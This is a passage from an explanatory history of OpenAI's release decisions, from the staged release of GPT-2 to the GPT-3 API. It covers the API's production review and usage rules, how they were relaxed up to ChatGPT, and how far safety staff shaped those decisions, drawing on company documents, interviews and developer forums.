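# OpenAI's release decisions from the GPT-3 API to ChatGPT and the influence of its safety staff

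## OpenAI, its safety staff and how influence can be judged

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that began as a nonprofit research laboratory. Between June 2020 and November 2022 it went from publishing research to selling and distributing AI systems on a large scale. It opened paid access to GPT-3, a program that writes text, and gradually loosened the rules for using it. It also released Codex, which writes computer code, and DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, and it made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, the default model for its customers. In November 2022 it launched the chatbot ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview". Throughout this period OpenAI employed people to foresee and limit the harm such systems might do. Their influence on the releases is hard to establish, because the company made its decisions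 in private and most accounts of those decisions come from people with a stake in how they are judged.

### Language models and access to them

A language model is a neural network, a large web of numerical connections, that predicts the next word in a text. Toby Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, compares the training to a guessing game. The developer feeds the network text from the internet, the network predicts what comes next, and the training software adjusts the strength of the connections according to how good the prediction was. These strengths, called weights or parameters, may number in the billions. To generate text, a user supplies an opening passage (a prompt), and the software picks a likely next word, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. For example, GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, was given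 two sentences about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and continued with a news story in which a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz explored their valley.

A model with no training beyond this is called a base model. It continues text plausibly but does not necessarily do what its user asks. Developers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to push it towards one kind of output. For instance, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then generate reviews by specifying a star rating and product category.

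A model's weights are a computer file. Anyone who has the file can run the model, fine-tune it for purposes its maker would never allow, and pass it on, and the maker cannot retrieve every copy. With an application programming interface, or API, the file stays on the company's servers, and customers send text and get text back. The company can then watch what customers do and cut them off. It can also charge them, so the choice of an API does not by itself show the company's motive.

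### OpenAI before GPT-3

OpenAI's declared aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Its 2018 Charter expressed concern about late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise covered only the last stretch before AGI and placed no limit on a race to release products like GPT-3. The Charter also said that safety and policy advocacy alone would be insufficient and that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of what AI can do. Staff could therefore cite the Charter to argue either for holding a model back or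 for going ahead.

OpenAI needed money to stay at the cutting edge, and in March 2019 *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) announced a for-profit arm that could take investment. Returns to the first investors were capped at 100 times their investment, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Three of its eight members worked there: Sam Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman, the chairman and chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other five were Adam D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman, Holden Karnofsky, Tasha McCauley and Shivon Zilis. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only those without one could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The board could also dismiss the chief executive, as it did with Altman in November 2023. On paper, the directors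 therefore had the last word on any release, but they could use that authority only if they learned of the release in time.

The founders still described OpenAI as a laboratory that focused exclusively on new technology and "not commercial products". Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion and became its exclusive cloud provider. In the announcement of the deal, Brockman (OpenAI, 2019) wrote that the obvious way to cover computing costs was to build a product, but that this would change the company's focus. He said OpenAI would instead license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. He told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology. Eleven months after the deal, OpenAI launched a product of its own, the GPT-3 API.

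### Who the safety staff were

"Safety staff" covers people in several teams with quite different work. The policy team studied misuse and social effects and drafted rules for using the models. The alignment team did technical research on getting models to do what people intend. Trust and safety employees detected and stopped abuse of products already in use. Applied, the division that built and sold the API, was a product team, though its people also dealt with misuse as it came up.

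Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, published a rough count of its staff in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (August 2022). About half were researchers. Of these, about 100 worked on capabilities (making models more powerful), 30 on alignment and 15 on policy, so about three in ten researchers were on the safety side. Hilton also named Applied Safety and Trust and Safety among the teams doing useful work on the most serious risks, but gave no numbers for them.

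Building models and working on safety overlapped among OpenAI's leaders from the start. Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, led the efforts to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and also ran several teams on long-term safety, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's profile *Dario Amodei*. His sister Daniela Amodei's posts included vice president of safety and policy, the newsletter Turing Post reported. Jack Clark headed the policy team at the time of GPT-2.

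Both Amodeis left around the end of 2020 and founded a rival company, Anthropic, with five colleagues. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), they said they wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group who agreed. Journalists later described sharper divisions than the interview suggested. Of the seven people on the main alignment team at the time of the split, Hilton counted four still at OpenAI in August 2022 and none at Anthropic. But most of OpenAI's work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, stopped after the departures.

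*Organizational update from OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2020) announced in December 2020 that Mira Murati would lead research, product and partnerships, and Altman called making AI safer a key part of her new role. The update named no new vice president of safety and policy. Murati became chief technology officer in May 2022, when Altman (2022), in *OpenAI leadership team update*, credited her with bringing research, product and partnerships together for DALL·E. The board's announcement of November 2023 described her as already leading the company's "research, product, and safety functions". As far as these announcements show, for most of the period the people who wanted to release a model and the people who worried about it both reported up to Murati, and she reported to Altman. A safety researcher with a good argument had few people to go through to reach someone who could act on it, but nobody at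 Murati's level was responsible only for safety.

### The staged release of GPT-2

Before GPT-3, OpenAI had already held back one language model, GPT-2. It announced the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), a post signed by research leaders and policy staff. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI published only a much smaller version and withheld the dataset, the training code and the larger weights. The signatories feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. They called the decision an experiment, admitted that they were not sure it was right, and knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model.

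Shevlane interviewed a senior member of the policy team, whom he calls Cameron, about how the decision came about. Staff played with the model inside the company during 2018, and some people urged Cameron not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, he used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit and posted samples for his colleagues, who grew more alarmed. Besides worrying about misuse, he wanted a symbolic break with the habit of publishing everything, so that the field would have some practice in restraint by the time it really mattered. A Google blog post in January 2019 gave him a reason to hurry. It listed the generation of realistic long articles among the exciting applications of a related system, and Cameron wanted OpenAI to frame the subject first.

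Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported a largely negative reaction among academics, who saw nothing special in GPT-2 and suspected a bid for media attention. Six months later, MIT Technology Review found opinion still split over whether OpenAI's handling of the release was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt.

OpenAI decided to release GPT-2 in stages after it had decided to withhold the full model. In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months; the term "staged release" first appeared in an update in May. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between the stages it watched for misuse and gave outside researchers access to the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one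 group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, and OpenAI said this result made it more cautious. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples to imitate how disinformation campaigns work. In a later Cornell survey, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million version's text 6.72. The small difference made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model.

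In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own review of the episode, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) found people discussing misuse on public forums but no sign that any of them had the skill or the plans to carry it out. They acknowledged that monitoring these forums could miss state-backed groups and sophisticated criminals, the people most able to do harm.

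Meanwhile other groups were building similar models. In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published Grover, which was trained on news articles and took less than two months to develop. They kept the largest version off the web until September but sent it to researchers who asked by email. In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 with about $43,000 worth of free computing from Google and that he meant to publish it. Clark talked to him about disinformation but did not quite change his mind. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI, then persuaded him not to publish by arguing that GPT-2 itself mattered little but that a norm of caution would matter a great deal for later systems. Leahy's model also turned out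 to be weaker than he had thought. In August two graduate students at Brown University put a 1.5-billion-parameter copy online that was a little worse than OpenAI's largest model and better than its second largest. In September a team at the software company Salesforce published a model with 1.6 billion parameters.

Shevlane estimates that the policy delayed by four to seven months the point at which a malicious actor could have downloaded a model comparable to the full GPT-2. He counts this as a partial success, with some reason, since the AI companies Hugging Face and AI21 Labs matched their own releases to OpenAI's schedule, even though AI21 disagreed about the danger. But the policy worked only as long as everyone able to build the model cooperated, and in 2019 that included students. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes this approach, staged release, as debated but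 still recommended. It also gives an example of what can go wrong, the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after its maker first offered hosted access.

In their 2019 review, Solaiman and colleagues observed that getting convincing text out of GPT-2 still took a lot of human effort, which gave someone a reason to build a public API for producing synthetic text at scale. They called this a substantial threat, because an easy interface lets unskilled people do what they otherwise could not. Seven months later OpenAI opened an API itself, though it set rules and monitored use.

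### Four questions about influence

The presence of safety staff at a company, or of their names on an announcement, does not show that they changed anything. Four questions bring the matter closer to something that evidence can settle, and they apply to each release after GPT-2:

1. Did safety staff propose the measure?
2. Could they have blocked the release?
3. Would commercial interest have produced the same result without them?
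4. Did the measure last?

For GPT-2, the evidence that safety staff proposed the measure is fairly good. Cameron says the decision originated with the policy team, and the reasons he gave, especially the symbolic one, are those of a policy team, though he was describing his own part in it. The policy staff alarmed their colleagues and won the argument, and the vice president of research and the chief scientist were among those who signed the announcement. But nothing in the record suggests that the policy team could have stopped publication if those two had disagreed. Such persuasion is real influence, but it depends on who is in charge, and at OpenAI that changed at the end of 2020.

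Commercial interest is harder to separate out. In February 2019 OpenAI had no product for sale, so withholding the weights earned it nothing directly, though critics charged that it attracted attention. Separating out commercial interest became much harder once the company had customers, because keeping a model on its own servers both prevented some misuse and protected its business. Measures that lost the company money or time, such as turning away paying customers or delaying a finished model, are therefore better evidence of influence than measures that served both safety and the business.

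The GPT-2 restrictions lasted nine months. People may drop a precaution early because they have learned that they can do without it, which does not make it a failure, or because a competitor has made it pointless. Both happened with GPT-2, and OpenAI's emphasis has shifted over time. In November 2019 OpenAI acknowledged that others had already released larger models, and said that it was completing its plan to give the field a full test case. Cameron told Shevlane that the rival models had contributed to the decision to release the full model. In a March 2024 comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) attributed the full release to the absence of significant misuse, without mentioning the rival models.

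### The kinds of evidence

That omission is typical of company documents. They are reliable sources for dates, rules and stated reasons, but companies write them for customers, regulators and recruits, and they tend to make a decision look more deliberate than it was. Employees face the same pressure when they write personal posts. Altman and Murati reviewed a draft of Hilton's post, and in March 2026 Hilton added a warning that OpenAI and its leaders have a strong tendency to make misleading statements.

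Research interviews can reveal what official accounts leave out. Shevlane conducted 42 between 2019 and 2021, while memories were fresh, and pseudonyms let people speak freely. However, he interviewed only those who agreed to talk, and people tend to remember their own role as larger than it was. Recollections by the makers of a famous product are also less reliable because the makers already know that it succeeded.

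Records of misuse undercount it because they include only what somebody noticed and chose to publish, and the company holds most of the data. Risk analyses written before a release show what staff foresaw, but seldom how much weight the decision-makers gave it. Experiments provide the strongest evidence of whether a safety technique worked, but they cover only what the company chose to measure and provide little evidence about why it adopted the technique.

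Journalists can report internal disputes that no company would publish, but they often rely on unnamed sources, many of whom have left the company or lost the dispute, and conflict makes a better story than agreement. Unlike the other kinds of source, witnesses under oath face penalties for lying. However, they testify years after the events, in lawsuits whose outcome may matter to them, and they answer only what the lawyers ask.

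## OpenAI's stated reasons and rules for the GPT-3 API

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced its first commercial product, an API through which customers could use models from the GPT-3 family. They could steer a model towards a task by showing it a few worked examples. The largest model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the full GPT-2, which OpenAI had thought too risky to publish sixteen months earlier. OpenAI began with a private beta for customers it had chosen, and according to VentureBeat it charged nothing for the first two months. In a list of questions and answers at the end of the announcement, OpenAI explained why it was now selling access to a far stronger model.

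### Three reasons for an API

OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the models, in this order:

1. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
2. Many of the models were so large that few organisations apart from big companies could run them, and an API would put them within reach of smaller businesses.
3. An API made it easier to respond to misuse. Since nobody could predict what people would build, it felt "inherently safer" to widen access over time than to publish a model whose availability OpenAI could no longer adjust.

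The cost of running large models is a good reason to offer an API but does little to justify keeping the weights private, since OpenAI could have published them and still sold small firms the same hosted access. The need for revenue does count against publication, because a competitor with the weights could have undercut OpenAI. The worry about misuse also counts against it, and nobody could tell from the announcement whether either motive alone would have been enough to keep the weights private.

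When OpenAI recounted the decision to the US government in March 2024, it quoted the revenue and misuse reasons but left out the cost of running the models, the reason that explains the decision least. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) also describes a mixed motive, partly commercial and partly a fear that people would use an open model for things like mass-producing disinformation. It cites OpenAI's announcement for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

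Executives spoke for the launch. The announcement is credited to Greg Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder, none of whom belonged to the policy or alignment teams, whereas policy staff had been among those who signed the GPT-2 announcement. Vanian (2020) interviewed Altman and Brockman for Fortune in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*. Altman said he did not think the company could succeed in its mission without doing things like this along the way, and borrowed a line from Walt Disney about making money in order to make more films. Brockman said OpenAI would refuse customers who wanted to send spam or harass people. Neither the interviews nor the announcement covered who had first suggested an API, which staff later discussed with Shevlane.

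### The safety text that came later

OpenAI revised the announcement (OpenAI, 2020) on 18 September 2020, so the current page is not the launch version. A blog copied the text as it stood on 31 July. That copy is probably close to the original, since VentureBeat quoted several of the same sentences on launch day. The revised page differs from the copy in its answers about misuse and bias.

The three reasons are the same in both versions, so OpenAI was already citing misuse before the public could have misused the API. In July, though, it said little about how it would respond. It promised to cut off uses that caused physical or mental harm, such as harassment, deliberate deception, radicalization, spam and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign), and said it had "individually vetted" the users so far.

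By September, OpenAI had added most of what people now remember as the GPT-3 safety rules. Every application had to pass a "production review" before going live. OpenAI would judge each application partly by how open-ended it was, and listed features that could make a text generator safer. It would now also cut off applications that did too little to stop misuse by their own users, even if the developer meant well.

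OpenAI also made smaller changes between July and September. In July it expected to "expand and refine" its categories of harmful use as it gained experience, while in September it planned to refine the categories of use it could support, partly to support more of them. It removed a sentence admitting that the models could cause harm in ways it had not thought of yet. But it became franker about bias. In July it said that biases appeared "on occasion" in the models' writing, and in September it dropped "on occasion." By September it had also finished the usage guidelines it was "developing" in July.

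These dates are for the written commitments, and OpenAI may have begun reviewing applications some weeks before it described the process. Still, the comparison suggests that OpenAI launched the API with a general intention to police its use and worked out the rules as customers arrived. Some of the earliest customers would have fit the September rules poorly, including Replika, which makes a companion chatbot, and Latitude, whose game AI Dungeon continues whatever story the player types.

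Controlling access also mattered because of how OpenAI had trained GPT-3. In OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), eight employees recalled that the company had at first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research artifact rather than a product, and had therefore filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. Once the company decided to sell the model, its rules for customers had to make up for some of the filtering it had not done.

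### The licence for Microsoft

On 22 September, four days after the revision, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services. It assured customers that their API access would not change. Microsoft called the licence exclusive, but OpenAI did not use that word in its post. The implications were not immediately clear, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft gets exclusive license for OpenAI's GPT-3 language model*.

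Microsoft's exclusive licence gave OpenAI another commercial motive for keeping GPT-3's weights private, because exclusive rights to the weights are worth little if anyone can download them. The deal also bears on OpenAI's argument about misuse, which depended on its ability to decide who could use GPT-3 and for what. OpenAI had just told outside developers that it would review every application, but its Microsoft announcement did not mention safety or misuse, or explain who would check Microsoft's products. The two companies may have settled this in the contract, but OpenAI did not say publicly whether its rules for smaller customers also applied to Microsoft, its largest.

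### How production review worked

Developers with access to the API could experiment on their own and show the results to a few people. An OpenAI employee explained on the company's forum that they needed approval to serve the output to more than five people, including colleagues and beta testers. A developer in the same thread wanted to use GPT-3 only to work out which musicians a public comment was about. The site would then look up the names in its own database and tag the comment, so users would not see any text from the model. The employee advised applying for approval anyway, because a live product would still depend on the output.

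In the September text OpenAI listed the questions it asked about each application: whether it supported this kind of use, how open-ended the application was, how risky it was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were. OpenAI turned these into a form, the Pre-Launch Review Request, which it later replaced. The process went as follows:

1. The developer read OpenAI's use case guidelines and confirmed this on the form.
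2. The developer described the application in no more than five lines and supplied a video of up to two minutes for each feature. The video had to show several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate, so that the reviewer could see how the application coped.
3. The developer stated the longest text a user could enter, the longest text the model could return, who the users would be, and what precautions were in place.
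4. OpenAI replied, typically within two business days, with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal.
5. A developer whose application OpenAI had refused could change it and try again. According to a developer's guide, *What it takes to build a product with OpenAI GPT-3*, each new feature in an approved application also needed a review.

The question about open-endedness carried particular weight. OpenAI considered an application open-ended if it let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt with little effort. Such an application in effect gives the API to the developer's users, whom OpenAI hasn't vetted, and if they can ask for anything, a reviewer can't foresee what they will do. A tool that only extracts keywords from a passage carries less risk because it is of little use to a propagandist. The guide also banned applications that reproduced the API, or OpenAI's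 own testing page, for people without their own access.

Developers could therefore win approval by restricting their applications. OpenAI's list of helpful constraints included human review of the output, filters, active monitoring, and limits on who could use the application, its topics, and the length of its input and output. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (March 2021) that it required measures such as rate limits (caps on how often someone can use an application), user verification and testing, or a human check before launch. It also tried to break applications itself, and it had built a filter that sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe. It set the filter to err on the side of caution, so the filter also flagged a good deal of harmless text.

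OpenAI wanted to avoid open-ended chatbots, but its documentation indicated that one confined to mathematics would probably be acceptable. Shevlane explains that a developer could set this limit by writing a hidden template with a few sample exchanges. In some of them the chatbot correctly answers a question about triangles or whole numbers, and in another it declines to name the Democratic candidate in the 1996 presidential election because it only discusses mathematics. The software adds the user's question to the end of the template, and the model tends to continue the pattern. This is a soft barrier because the model may not generalise as the developer hopes, but the prompts pass through OpenAI's servers, so the company could in principle notice if the developer later removed the restriction.

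### The use case guidelines

The guidelines sorted applications into those that OpenAI almost always approved, such as keyword extraction; those that it did not allow, such as spam; and those that it decided case by case, such as tools that helped people write social media posts. In *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, Tingiris (2021) warned that only the review could determine whether OpenAI would allow an application. He quoted OpenAI's broad definition of safety as freedom from conditions that can cause physical, psychological or social harm, including distress and misinformation.

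Rules for the middle group could be very detailed. In a forum thread titled *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer quoted a guideline under which OpenAI "sometimes" approved tools for summarising text, if the user could enter no more than a paragraph. OpenAI set this limit at 150 tokens (a token is a chunk of about four characters). The developer could not tell whether the limit applied to everything a user submitted or to each request sent to the model. If it applied to each request, software could get round it by cutting a long text into pieces.

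In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, another forum thread, a developer complained that OpenAI had changed its chatbot rules when the developer's team was halfway through building a product. Someone replying on OpenAI's behalf said that a chatbot might give wrong advice in a medical emergency, encourage self-harm, spread prejudice or incite violence, so OpenAI allowed only chatbots with a clear business purpose or value to the user. The developer answered that a game character was unlikely to mislead anyone about their health, and that a ban on "non-platonic" replies had nothing to do with these dangers and served only to protect OpenAI from bad publicity.

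The developer had a point. Turning away paying customers is some evidence that OpenAI was really concerned about safety, but a young company selling an unpredictable product also has business reasons to avoid embarrassing headlines. A rule against romantic chatbots serves either purpose. The case for a safety motive is stronger for uses such as automated propaganda, which would harm third parties who might never know that GPT-3 was involved.

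### One application under review

Suppose that a chain of garden centres wants an assistant on its website that answers questions about plants. In the first version, visitors can type anything into a box without an account, and the site sends their words straight to GPT-3 and displays up to a page of text in reply. Although the company intends the assistant to give plant advice, a visitor could also use it to write fake product reviews or a few hundred spam emails at the company's expense. Under OpenAI's criteria, this version is almost entirely open-ended, and the reviewers would probably reject it or ask for changes.

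The company therefore limits what the assistant can do. Customers have to log in, and they can ask 20 questions a day of up to 200 characters each. The software puts each question into a template with sample exchanges, adds the relevant passage from the company's care leaflets, and stops the answer at about 80 words. OpenAI's filter then checks the answer. A notice tells customers that a computer wrote it, since OpenAI did not allow applications that misled people into thinking a human was replying. Customers can report bad answers with a button. If a customer writes that a child or a dog has eaten a plant, the site shows the number of a poisons helpline instead of sending the message to the model. The company films the assistant answering a question about pruning roses and then declining to write a speech for a mayoral candidate.

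This version would have had a good chance of approval. Tingiris's handbook explains how to build a similar application, which answers questions only from a file that the developer supplies. It concludes that the application was "almost-always approvable" under the guidelines, though not guaranteed approval.

Now the marketing department asks for a second tool, to write tweets about the spring sale and post them automatically. OpenAI would have refused this from February 2021 at the latest. By then it had made clear that it did not permit generators of tweets or Instagram posts, and according to the developer's guide it also barred software from posting to social media without a person's involvement. Tweets about compost would harm nobody, but the same tool would suit someone running a disinformation campaign, and OpenAI refused all tools of this kind.

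The example also shows how much the process relied on the applicant. The reviewers judged a short description, a video the developer had chosen to make, and the developer's account of the precautions. A dishonest developer could have filmed one application and launched another, and only later monitoring could have caught it.

### How the rules changed

OpenAI kept a public log of changes to its rules, which still appears at the end of its *Usage policies* (2026). The table lists the log's entries up to the launch of ChatGPT, along with the dates of the revised announcement (September 2020) and the end of the waiting list.

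| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 18 September 2020 | OpenAI describes mandatory production review |
| 26 February 2021 | Clarifies that tweet and Instagram generators are not permitted |
| 12 March 2021 | Adds detailed requirements for case-by-case uses |
| 4 August 2021 | Adds information on generating computer code |
| 15 November 2021 | Adds content guidelines; revises the lists of approved and disallowed uses |
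| 18 November 2021 | Ends the waiting list for the API |
| 19 January 2022 | Simplifies the guidelines on copywriting and article writing |
| 9 March 2022 | Reorganises the guidelines as "App Review" |
| 7 June 2022 | Sorts applications into categories, each with its requirements |
| 25 October 2022 | Lets developers launch without waiting for approval |
| 9 November 2022 | Stops requiring developers to register applications |

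The entries up to November 2021 mostly add rules or detail, and the 2022 entries simplify or remove them. The entries are a line or two long and seldom include a reason. Some changes resulted from people misusing the API.

Developers had to get through a waiting list before they could experiment with the API, and pass a production review before they could release a product to the public. When OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list, it credited "safety progress", citing models that followed instructions better, a free content filter, its monitoring for misuse, and its ability to review applications before they went live. At the same time, it barred customers from knowingly generating nine kinds of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult material, political campaigning, spam, deception and malware. It banned adult content because its systems could not yet reliably tell harmful uses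 from acceptable ones, and it intended to allow some such categories later.

Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) took the decision as a sign that OpenAI thought GPT-3 was safe enough and that it could monitor the model well enough. That is a fair reading of what the company believed, but OpenAI published no figures with the announcement, such as how much misuse the filter caught or how many accounts it had closed, so outsiders could not check whether the belief was justified. IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* found it unclear whether OpenAI would still review each project. The change log shows that OpenAI kept requiring approval for another eleven months.

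There is better evidence that OpenAI relaxed its view of one restriction because it had learned something. It had limited how much text an application could produce because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. *Lessons learned* reports that a trial of longer outputs showed these limits had little effect on violations of the rules. If that is right, the limits mainly inconvenienced honest customers. The eight employees had come to think that short messages amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger.

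OpenAI ended advance approval in two steps. Under the shorter App Registration form, developers could launch as soon as they had submitted it, if they followed the rules and sent an identifier for each end user to help trace abuse to a person. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, a forum thread about the change, one participant called it "a sort of self-assessment" and recalled long delays under the old system, although OpenAI had advertised reviews of two business days. Another worried about spending months on a product and learning only after launch that it broke a rule. The earlier review had protected developers from that risk, as well as protecting the public.

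Two weeks later, on 9 November 2022, OpenAI dropped registration and said that it would look for violations by automated and manual means. According to its explanation, which a developer copied into the thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, the company believed the change would prevent misuse more effectively and reduce "up-front friction for developers". The claim about misuse is plausible, because monitoring covers what people do with an application rather than what the developer says they will do, and staff who no longer read forms have more time to investigate abuse. But monitoring usually catches harm after it has begun. OpenAI could have kept registration alongside monitoring, so saving effort for developers and itself must have been part of the reason.

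Three weeks later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot that would talk about almost anything with anyone who signed up. Under the rules of 2020 and 2021, an outside developer would have struggled to get such a product approved, though those rules applied only to customers, not to OpenAI's own products. Nothing in the log connects the two events, but they suggest that by November 2022 OpenAI had largely stopped treating open-endedness as a reason to hold a product back.

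OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), which merged the company's separate rules in February 2023, still prohibited hateful and harassing content, malware, adult material, fraud and political campaigning, among other things. It also required chatbots to disclose that they were automated. It no longer banned tweet generators or included a test of how open-ended an application was. The dropped rules had obliged customers to redesign or delay products, whereas most of the remaining ones would slow customers down only if OpenAI chose to enforce them.

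### Authorship and enforcement

Executives signed the announcement of the API's launch, and the post that ended the waiting list has no individual author. *Lessons learned*, which covers what had gone wrong and what the company had changed, has eight authors, including Miles Brundage of the policy team and Jan Leike of the alignment team. These bylines are weak evidence that executives made the decisions and safety staff explained the consequences, because the head of a product normally announces it, whoever shaped its rules, and anyone could have written the unsigned post. *Lessons learned* also thanks Altman, Brockman, Murati, Sutskever and Welinder for feedback on the post and related work, so OpenAI's leaders evidently took an interest in what the safety staff wrote. None of these documents shows whether the safety staff had the same chance to comment on the launch announcement, or whether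 anyone objected to it.

The clearest sign that safety staff had power is that OpenAI's forms for production review and registration gave an email address for questions to its "safety specialists". In the thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, an employee who had just joined to work on the API's safety processes confirmed that the review existed primarily to ensure that products were safe. The employee added that the company wanted to help people get approved and tried to give feedback when it refused a request. For about two years, OpenAI therefore had a review process involving safety specialists that could keep a paying customer's product off the market, although this power extended only to what customers built. The documents do not show whether the specialists belonged to the policy team or to Applied, or whether a manager could overrule them.

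OpenAI also did not publish how strictly it applied the rules. In March 2021 it reported that more than 300 applications were live and that it reviewed all of them, but it did not say how many it had refused, so the figure does not show how demanding the review was. Enforcement could also be slow. The programmer Jason Rohrer opened a site of GPT-3 chatbots to the public in the summer of 2020, and OpenAI did not tell him to restrict it or shut it down until about a year later, according to Futurism. *Lessons learned* acknowledges that staff took longer to deal with some misuse where they had no clear policy on it.

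## Interviews with staff on how GPT-3 was released

OpenAI's documents explain why it offered GPT-3 through an API, but not the order in which its staff arrived at those reasons. Shevlane asked two employees about this for the second chapter of his thesis. They said that researchers first built the API for internal use and that the idea of selling access came later. The researchers who made GPT-3 had meanwhile tried to keep it from attracting attention.

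### The interviews and their limits

Shevlane held 42 interviews, most about an hour long, with 37 people. He met some of them at conferences and found others by sending bulk emails to people who had written conference papers. Most of the people he emailed never answered, and he suspects that those who did were unusually interested in the risks of AI or in how the field publishes its work. For events inside OpenAI, the chapter on GPT-3 relies on two employees he calls Cameron and Robin. Cameron, a member of the policy team, had also described the GPT-2 decision. Two employees' accounts can't represent the whole company, and the pseudonyms make it hard for readers to judge what either was in a position to see.

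Shevlane says one conversation with Cameron took place in November 2021, but also that it was four months after the API's beta began, so he probably meant November 2020. He spoke to Robin in March 2021 and evidently again later, since they discussed problems with the game AI Dungeon that became known that April. Both employees were therefore describing fairly recent events, before anyone knew how successful OpenAI's products would become, and their accounts do not cover the releases of 2022.

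Shevlane's thesis is a study of the AI research field, and he did not have free access to OpenAI's internal workings. He describes the release of GPT-3 as a strategy for preventing misuse, but cautions that he makes no claim about how OpenAI reached its decisions. Many of the people who made them may never have thought in those terms, or the strategy may have been mainly commercial, with protection against misuse as a bonus. His theory of why an API helps to prevent misuse could be right even if nobody at OpenAI had it in mind. He discloses that he joined DeepMind, a rival laboratory, in April 2022, after finishing a draft.

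### A deliberately dull paper

OpenAI's researchers published their paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, shortly before the company launched the API. They found that a large enough language model can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. In one prompt, they asked for a translation from English to French, gave the French for "sea otter" as an example, and ended with "cheese", which the model should translate as "fromage". GPT-3 could also answer trivia questions, correct grammar and write news articles that readers generally could not tell from real ones.

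Some researchers saw GPT-3 as a step towards AGI because it could do so many things. People who worry about AGI often fear that someone will build it before anyone knows how to make it safe, so they are wary of publishing anything that speeds up its development. The GPT-3 paper was an obvious example because it showed other laboratories that they could gain new abilities largely by training bigger models on more text with more computing power.

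Cameron told Shevlane that GPT-3 "existed for a long time before the paper came out" and that OpenAI had delayed the paper because of concerns about AGI. The delay lasted some months, which he thought hardly counted. The wait was tense because another laboratory could have published first. OpenAI also held back its papers on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size, training data and computation.

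When the researchers did publish, they tried not to cause a stir. Cameron said they thought it responsible to release "just a really big, dull paper", and they filled it with graphs and analysis from several disciplines. They discussed the model's weaknesses at length and gave little prominence to samples of its writing, which would have shown laypeople most easily what it could do. OpenAI did not publish a blog post about the paper, and the researchers announced it themselves on Twitter. For GPT-2, by contrast, the company had published a striking story about unicorns along with a public warning, partly to set an example of restraint.

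The paper's dullness is better evidence of concern about safety than its delay. A company preparing a product might delay a paper to keep information from competitors, but it would have little commercial reason to make its best model sound boring. Researchers also build their careers on papers that people notice. However, Cameron does not say who proposed either measure, and the people in charge of building GPT-3 also ran teams working on long-term safety at the time. The episode shows that concern about AGI could change how OpenAI published its research, but not that the policy team could have imposed such a change on researchers who disagreed.

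Robin's account suggests that staff rarely settled their arguments about such papers. A paper on scaling could make the field more rigorous, which might help safety, or it could lead governments and companies to spend heavily on computing and race each other. Staff could look at how people had received similar papers, but Robin said that much of the debate stayed too abstract to resolve.

Connor Leahy, the student who had decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2, thought that OpenAI should not have published the research at all. He told Shevlane that before GPT-3, most researchers thought just making models bigger was silly, and that this had usefully slowed the field. He called what OpenAI did "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever". By early 2022, DeepMind, Huawei and a South Korean company had all trained models similar to GPT-3, as had Microsoft and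 the chipmaker NVIDIA, working together. Some of them might have done so anyway, but a few months' delay clearly did not stop other laboratories from using the idea.

### From internal tool to product

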